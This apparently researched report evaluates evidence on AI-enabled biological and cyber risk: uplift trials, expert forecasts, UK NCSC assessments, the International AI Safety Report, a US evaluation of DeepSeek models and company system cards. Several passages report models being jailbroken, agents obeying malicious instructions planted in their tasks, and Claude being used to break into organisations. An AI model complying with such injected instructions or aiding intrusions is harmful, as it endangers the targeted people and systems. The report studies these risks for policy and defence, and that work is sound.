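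The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the day, but the experiment was too small to support that. With just four internet-only teams, RAND would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if chatbots raised the average plan by nearly two standard deviations, enough to move a middling plan into the top 3% or 4%. RAND acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than the chatbots did, and that it had not measured how far the models fell short. Most teams were also meant to include someone with experience in biology, so the study provided little evidence about novices.

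OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4. According to VentureBeat, half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose people in each group to have GPT-4 as well. The participants then wrote answers to tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher than students without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

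With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which are conventionally considered large. Maginative's *Does ChatGPT Make Developing Bioweapons Easier?* notes that OpenAI admitted the trial had too few participants for firm conclusions. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, urged policymakers not to treat either trial as conclusive. Nine months later, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, still considered the evidence to be at an early stage and often speculative.

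The two trials support a narrower claim, that the chatbots of 2023 did not make attack planning dramatically easier. They give no reason to feel reassured about later models, and Mouton and colleagues recommended monitoring how the technology developed.

### The National Academies' review

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a review that a committee of American scientists wrote at the request of the Department of Defense. It concerns specialised software for modelling and designing biological molecules and organisms, so people who cite it on what novices can do with chatbots such as ChatGPT are misapplying it.

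The committee judged that such software could design simple molecules but not a new virus. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI had helped them design working viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a known virus, so their result does not flatly contradict the committee, but it shows how quickly a statement about current tools can go out of date.

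The committee's advice has lasted better. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the committee preferred to name the developments that would raise the risk and decide in advance what to do if they appeared, rather than impose blanket restrictions based on hypothetical dangers. Governments can follow this advice even if the committee was wrong about when the developments would come. An academy can say with authority what scientists agree on, but it works too slowly to track abilities that change every few months.

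### A threshold that AI had nearly reached

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the whole path from AI's abilities to an epidemic. According to TIME, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

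*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Models also did far better than typical specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own fields.

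In the 2022 tournament and on the institute's monthly panel, forecasters had also underestimated how soon AI would pass written tests. The mistake mattered more here because the experts had linked a fivefold rise in risk to the result.

A conditional forecast commits people to a new number once the condition comes true, so the estimate for 2028 should now be near 1.5%. But in a second survey, begun after o3's result was public, the institute asked another 77 experts and superforecasters, and their median was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). This survey used a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, which should have pushed the figure up.

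The second group may have disagreed with the first, or not have heard about o3. The first group may also have expected an AI able to beat the virologists to be far more capable in other ways than o3 turned out to be. If so, the 1.5% forecast was about a more powerful AI than the one that passed the test. Anyone who quotes that figure as the current risk should explain why the later group didn't agree.

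The study's findings on safeguards depend less on when AI reaches a given level. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Safeguards before proof

By the time the institute published these forecasts in July 2025, AI companies had begun to act on the same concern. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it reserved for models that might help people make biological and similar weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's "high" level of biological capability, a step that AI Digest's respondents had given a 30% chance. Both companies called their decisions precautionary. Anthropic could no longer rule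 out that its model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but had not established that it was. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic did have some evidence. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the company's own trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made a bolder claim, telling TIME that the company's modelling suggested a malicious user might be able to synthesise a pandemic virus.

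The bolder claim needed much better evidence than the decision did. Until early 2025, companies could point to tests on which their models did worse than biologists. METR (2026) explains that once models outperformed them, those tests could no longer rule out danger. It adds that a rigorous experiment takes many weeks, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between training a model and deploying it. Safeguards also take months to develop, so a company that waits for proof will have them too late. A missing safeguard might contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one mainly causes models to refuse legitimate questions from scientists.

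Later evidence that novices gained little would therefore not show that the companies were wrong to act, but it does count against people who took the safeguards as proof that the models were dangerous. An AI company knows before anyone else what its new model can do, but in 2025 neither company had a study large enough to show what a novice could do with it.

### Written tasks

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government and has early access to them, which most outside researchers lack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models outperformed biologists with doctorates at giving advice on failed experiments. Non-experts who used AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as people who used only the internet. Because the institute repeats its tests on each new model, it is well placed to judge what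 models know and how fast this is changing. For security reasons, however, it publishes few details of its biological tests, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Zhang and colleagues found gains of similar size in work that people can do entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice ones.

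The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices missed some correct answers the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so that finding mostly concerns models released before the stronger protections.

Amazon's result was more reassuring. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Most had to have taken at least one relevant college course. Some used an AI model from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned without AI one day and revised with it the next. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

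Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift for radiological attacks but not for biological ones, even though the model sometimes gave instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Zhang and colleagues had asked questions with right answers, which a model can help with one at a time, whereas a plan can fail because of a single weak step that a novice may not notice. Most of Gupta's team worked at Amazon, which had an interest in finding its own model safe, but they reported an unwelcome result for radiological weapons. They tested one model before its release, so their findings may not hold for stronger models.

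### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 77 people with minimal laboratory experience to use both AI models and the internet, and 76 others to use only the internet. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without a teacher or written procedures, on tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, without the usual safety filters.

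Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because the actual rates were much lower, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, and combining all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it. It probably didn't produce the fourfold gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks.

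Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

Before the results were out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecast of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

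| Group | With the internet only | With AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They thought nearly a third of novices would succeed even without AI, perhaps because they rarely see anyone try to learn these skills without a teacher. Kahneman and Klein would call this uneven expertise. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which had made their forecasts of AI benchmarks worse but helped them here. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

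The trial has not settled why novices failed. Many people assumed that they lacked "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to put into words. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a 2026 study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that needs only a computer. Only 29 had used a workable plan in the laboratory, and 12 of them finished the task, so their success rate was 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

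Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. They admit that people with the wrong plan might have failed at the practical work anyway.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that society should not rely on inexperience to stop attackers. The trial results partly contradict them, since more than nine in ten novices failed even with free materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But attackers could take longer than eight weeks, or recruit someone with training. SecureBio's evidence is useful but deserves some caution. The organization helped create the virology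 test, helped show that o3 had matched the top virologists, and supplied several of Zhang's co-authors, so these are not four independent sources of alarm.

A randomized trial by a group that doesn't sell AI is the best way to find out what novices can do, but it is slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which had a researcher helping to run it. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the 2025 trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That gave AI companies some influence, but Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

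### How likely an attack is

None of these experiments measured the likelihood of an attack, which depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they can get materials and whether somebody stops them. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. So the forecasters thought a fivefold rise in novices' success would only about double the overall risk, which also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills.

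*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from AI capabilities, estimates the resulting risk of attack, and reaches figures of the same order of magnitude. It estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an attack from about 0.15% to 1.0%, and stresses how uncertain this is. Its acknowledgements thank the Forecasting Research Institute for help with a survey and several of Active Site's researchers for discussions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a fully independent source.

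Events will not soon show which of these estimates is right, because even ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower one. The chance of ten such years is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Forecasters can still help by estimating how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. Intelligence agencies and police are probably better placed to estimate the likelihood of an attack because they see actual plots, but they publish little of what they know.

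AI companies see some attempts at misuse too. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that worried the company (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that people had got round the company's safeguards, but that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not say they meant harm. The cases are not evidence of an attempted attack, but they suggest that studying only beginners could miss some of the danger, because trained people can recognise and correct a model's bad advice. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

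## Assessments written for governments

Intelligence agencies publish little about would-be biological attackers, but Britain's have been more open about hackers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts of how AI would change cyberattacks in January 2024 and May 2025, and most of them can now be checked against events. Governments also take advice from scientists, through the International AI Safety Report, and from their own testing bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NCSC gives a probability for most of its judgments, while the scientists decline to give any.

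### Probabilities in words

British intelligence analysts use seven fixed terms for probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate range for each.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
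| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on numerical data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. Readers can still score the forecasts roughly. The Brier penalty for calling an event "unlikely" is between 0.06 and 0.12 if it doesn't happen and between 0.42 and 0.56 if it does. The penalty for calling an event "almost certain" is at least 0.90 if it doesn't happen.

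Readers who don't know the scale can easily misread it. "Realistic possibility" means almost even odds, though it sounds like an outside chance. The terms also change when other people repeat them. In June 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI tools on known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure technology, according to The Record. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary by RUSI, the think tank where the NCSC's chief executive had spoken, changed this to "likely", which could mean as little as 55%. The NCSC has also been loose with its own terms. Its 2024 assessment called it "likely" that criminals' use of AI would contribute to the ransomware threat, but its press release said the threat was "expected to rise".

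Analysts are also supposed to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. Without a rating, readers can't tell whether an analyst who calls an attack unlikely has good evidence or almost none. The NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 include no confidence ratings, although readers most need them on fast-moving subjects such as AI.

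### The NCSC's record

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, covered the next two years and assumed no breakthrough towards AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025 and warned that "technical surprise is likely". The table lists the main judgments.

| Judgment | Made in | Stated likelihood | Evidence by December 2026 |
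|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | 2024 | Almost certain | Probably right, but nobody knows by how much |
| Only well-resourced experts will make sophisticated use of AI | 2024 | Highly likely | Mostly right until 2025, then increasingly wrong |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely | No public case |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws will be the most important development | 2025 | Highly likely | Right |
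| AI will shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | 2025 | Almost certain | The time is shorter, but AI's part in this is unclear |
| More groups will gain AI tools for breaking into systems | 2025 | Highly likely | Right |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | 2025 | Realistic possibility | Hard to check |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will appear | 2025 | Unlikely | No known case, but models are close |

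None of these judgments has clearly failed, partly because many were hard to get wrong. Five of the six key judgments in 2025 contain the words "almost certainly". One of them is that AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more efficient, which nobody following the subject would have disputed. The NCSC deserves more credit for the judgments it made with less confidence.

### Volume and speed

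The forecast of more attacks is hard to check because AI is only one of the things that affect their number. In its annual reviews, the NCSC counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 the year after. Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, adds that incidents with a serious impact on government, people or the economy rose by 50%. But the total number of incidents the agency handled hardly changed, from 430 to 429. The attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer, one of the best-known British attacks of 2025, began with an impersonation, which doesn't require AI.

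The growth then seems to have stopped for a while. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency was still dealing with about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same rate as 204 a year. Software makers issued record numbers of fixes that summer, but by September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The NCSC did not describe "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks until 24 November, when it dated the rise to September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It gave no figures, and some of those attacks might have happened without AI. The clearest evidence for the 2024 forecast therefore came after the two-year period it covered.

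The NCSC had confirmed the forecast itself sooner, in December 2024, when it listed criminals' use of AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks among the current threats. But the incident counts above cannot show that AI was the cause.

The evidence on how quickly attackers act is better. Security researchers at Google's Mandiant estimated that the average gap between a fix becoming available and the first attack fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. This agrees with the NCSC's statement in May 2025 that the time had "shrunk to days". The agency added that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had used about 24% of them on or before the day of disclosure in 2024 and about 29% in 2025, a change in the direction the NCSC expected. However, the interval had been shrinking for years before AI could contribute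 much, so extending the trend would have produced the same forecast. Flaws exploited before disclosure are also weak evidence of how quickly attackers use AI to study published ones.

### Who gained advanced abilities

In 2024 the NCSC sorted attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each. AI would help novices most with writing deceptive messages, though from a low base, and would not help them move through a network after breaking in. It would help skilled criminals only a little with making malware. Only the most capable states might use AI to write malware that evades detection, because this would require training a model on a large, high-quality collection of exploits, which few others had.

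The agency's last point was its most important mistake. General models trained to write code, such as Claude Mythos, also became good at hacking. Criminals didn't need a private collection of exploits if they could rent or download a capable model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into networks and steal data from at least 17 organisations. Anthropic is the only source for most of the details, but this is the kind of help that the NCSC had expected only well-resourced groups to have.

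The NCSC corrected itself fairly quickly. It had predicted that AI would bring limited gains in finding and exploiting flaws. Sixteen months later, almost a year before Mythos, it judged that finding and exploiting flaws was highly likely to be AI's most significant contribution to cyberattacks. It also judged that most groups would adapt commercial or freely available models instead of building their own. It still expected only highly capable states to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

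Martin reports an FBI warning that by late 2026 both criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using Artex, a software framework that lets AI agents search for weaknesses in computer systems and break in. The NCSC said such frameworks worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But it also said that they exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave attackers no ability a typical hacker lacked. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. More people now have competent help, but no public evidence shows that ordinary criminals can do what the best state hackers do. Outsiders can't measure the gap between the two groups because state operations are the hardest to observe.

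The NCSC's judgment that fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" still stands, though more weakly than when the agency made it. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points, which fits the NCSC's statement that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. In summer 2026 several companies' models reached real systems during security tests. These attacks were automated but hardly advanced, since the models mostly used basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

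Then, on 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaw. A test environment is in some ways easier to break into than a defended company, since nobody tries to stop the intruder unless the designers add defenders. Still, a probability of 25% to 35% now looks low. Anyone scoring it will also have to decide whether "to 2027" includes 2027, because the NCSC did not explain this.

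### The surge in software flaws

From January to mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws were added to public records, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. People can use the higher total and the steady share to support opposite conclusions.

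The reassuring reading is that AI has so far mainly helped people find flaws, and that attackers still ignore nearly 99 in 100 of them. The software's maker has often already fixed a recorded flaw. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, noted that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

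The same percentage can also be read as worrying, because a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. A 1.4% share of 100,000 is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Defenders have to fix each of these flaws before an attacker reaches them. The share for 2026 may also grow, because attackers have had less time to use flaws disclosed in October than those disclosed in January.

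Both readings can be true if attackers have more flaws to choose from but aren't launching many more attacks. A hacker who has 20 ways into a company instead of 10 still breaks into one company. The figures support the NCSC's judgment that finding flaws would be AI's main contribution, but they are weak evidence of how much harm has followed. They also omit flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, which matter most for advanced attacks.

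Even within the NCSC, assessments differ in emphasis. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences were not mature enough to trust. The annual review in November concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them. Horne has similarly argued that the longer-term effect could be positive (Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*). These statements don't contradict each other because they concern different periods, but none gives a date for the shift in advantage from attackers to defenders.

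### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the science of AI safety. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

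Independent researchers draft the chapters, the panel and outside reviewers comment, and the writers, led by Bengio, decide what to publish. Their mandate is to summarise evidence about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. They don't recommend policies, which helps governments with opposed policies support the same document. Bengio has campaigned publicly about catastrophic risks and founded a nonprofit to develop safer AI, so he is not neutral, but the panel includes people who disagree with him.

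The report sets out disagreements without settling them. The January 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that current AI was not capable enough to cause loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Views differed on the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe, had recorded a dissent in the interim version because he worried that its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

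The writers gave no probability for any of these views. They also gave none for the pace of progress, which the first edition said might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In February 2026 the second edition again said that a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration were all plausible up to 2030. Nobody can score such a statement for accuracy, because it is consistent with every outcome.

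Refusing to give numbers has some justification under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the right model. An average of "implausible" and "likely" would describe almost nobody's view. But the panel could have published the spread of its members' probabilities, as the monthly panel described earlier does. An official who has to divide a budget between risks needs to know whether "modest" means 1% or 20%, and the NCSC's scale shows that a government body can specify this without false precision.

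### How quickly the report aged

Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced o3, and Bengio added a note before publication. He wrote that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought was out of reach, and he warned that progress might continue quickly or even accelerate. The table compares some of the report's statements about capability and safeguards with later events.

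| Edition | Statement | What overtook it | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Description of the best models' reasoning | OpenAI's o3 | 40 days before |
| January 2025 | A leading company had raised its biological risk rating to medium | OpenAI treated its agent as high | Under 6 months |
| January 2025 | AI can't independently carry out programming projects lasting several days | METR measured a 27-hour time horizon | 22 months |
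| February 2026 | AI agents can reliably do programming tasks that take people about half an hour | METR measured just over 3 hours at 80% success | 3 months |

The third statement is the least clearly out of date, since METR's 27-hour figure applies to tidy tasks at a 50% success rate. The fourth is more telling because its figure was about right when the writers chose it, but three months after publication the best model could handle tasks six times as long.

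Bengio accepted that a yearly report could not keep up, and the team published two shorter updates in late 2025. The first, in October, covered new capabilities, including the Olympiad gold medal, and the precautionary safeguards that several companies had adopted. The second, in November, covered those safeguards and reported that attackers could still get past them within ten tries about half the time. The first edition's description of biological safeguards had become badly outdated in the nine months before the first update.

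The parts about method have lasted better. The first edition warned that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in use, and that governments would have to act before the evidence was complete. The Active Site trial and the dispute over safeguards show both problems. A reader in December 2026 can still learn from either edition why AI risks are hard to measure, but needs another source for what AI can do.

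### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and gave it more responsibility for national security and competition. A month later, the White House used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions.

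CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including some of CAISI's own. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers, so the results don't depend on how DeepSeek runs its service.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in programming and hacking. The differences in security were much greater. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found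 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Critics objected more to the government's interpretation of the results than to the measurements themselves. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The software developer Eric Hartford replied, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and no sign that the models sent users' data to China. A model that follows harmful instructions is poorly defended, but this does not mean its makers designed it to spy.

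The comparison of safeguards is also uneven, because most of the American models ran on their companies' own services, where extra filters can block requests, while DeepSeek's ran without any protection a service might add. The test is fair for somebody who plans to download DeepSeek's model and use it as it comes, but less fair as a comparison of how much care the companies take over safety. In its test for party narratives, CAISI didn't check whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

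CAISI's finding on capability is the best supported, because other evidence agrees with it. In 2026 the AI Futures Project still estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind. CAISI's security figures are useful to people choosing a model, but they describe versions from 2025, and a developer can fix such weaknesses in the next release.

### Secrets, ministers and delays

Government assessors have access to information that researchers and forecasters lack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combines classified intelligence with industry and academic sources, and it helps victims after attacks. It could therefore report that three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure had links to hostile states (Reuters' *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks on critical systems are linked to hostile* (2026)), a figure no survey or market could have produced.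 But readers cannot inspect the evidence behind that figure, or most of the UK AI Security Institute's biological tests.

AI companies also give government testers access that they rarely give other outsiders. In 2025 CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI fixed them. Such testing is useful even if CAISI never publishes a forecast, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, which might make testers reluctant to embarrass them.

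Ministers decide when some of these judgments become public. Pat McFadden, then a senior British minister, released the NCSC's 2025 assessment at the agency's own conference, saying the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" (Tech Monitor), so officials may have known its contents for some time. Agencies can also benefit from raising alarm. The NCSC's November 2026 warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents came with plans for a £70 million centre to find weaknesses and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

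The NCSC has said repeatedly that AI exploits old weaknesses and that basic precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is a poor argument for an expensive new programme, so the NCSC has not simply exaggerated the risk. Political pressure is easier to see in American decisions. CAISI's test for party narratives followed an instruction from the White House, and TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The lack of American backing weakened the report's main advantage over an ordinary scientific review, which is that rival governments accept it as common ground, but it didn't make the evidence worse.

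Formal assessments are slow to produce, and the NCSC now publishes blog posts between them. It publishes these when something changes, as it did on 1 December, but they usually lack the formal probabilities that allow the assessments to be scored. The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections to 2028.

Some of the agency's new forecasts are again too easy. It expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in cyber operations by 2028, but it had already said in 2024 that every type of attacker was using AI to some degree. In a bolder forecast, the agency considers it highly likely that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) gave a similar warning in its headline but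 left out the 10% to 20% chance that no such attack happens. The attack would be hard to hide, but only investigators, probably including the NCSC, may be able to tell whether AI powered the malware.

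## AI companies judging their own models

Government testers can examine a model only if its maker lets them. The maker's own staff can test it throughout training, read the reasoning it writes as it works, and see what happens when their colleagues use it. But the company makes money by selling the model. In 2026 outsiders were able to check company judgments about how much AI speeds up the companies' own staff, how good Anthropic's Mythos model was at hacking, and how safely OpenAI's agents behaved.

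### From test scores to a verdict

A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rates the model in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes an obstacle to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks from them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

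Staff choose tests to stand in for these abilities. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, a set of hacking puzzles that an earlier model had mostly failed. Sol scored 96.7%, above OpenAI's threshold for High. To test whether Sol reached Critical, OpenAI had it examine widely used software, including web browsers, for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete attack, so OpenAI rated it High.

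The evidence that Sol had not reached Critical is weaker than the evidence that it had reached High, because a model that fails a test might pass with better instructions or more time. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound. For this card, the company also replaced some of its self-improvement tests, because models were close to full marks on one and another contained problems that nobody could solve under test conditions. These changes are sensible, but they make it hard for outsiders to follow a trend from one model to the next.

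OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. Sol completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the previous model. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's.

Companies also survey their staff, mainly to judge how much AI speeds up research. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

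### Three frameworks and their changes

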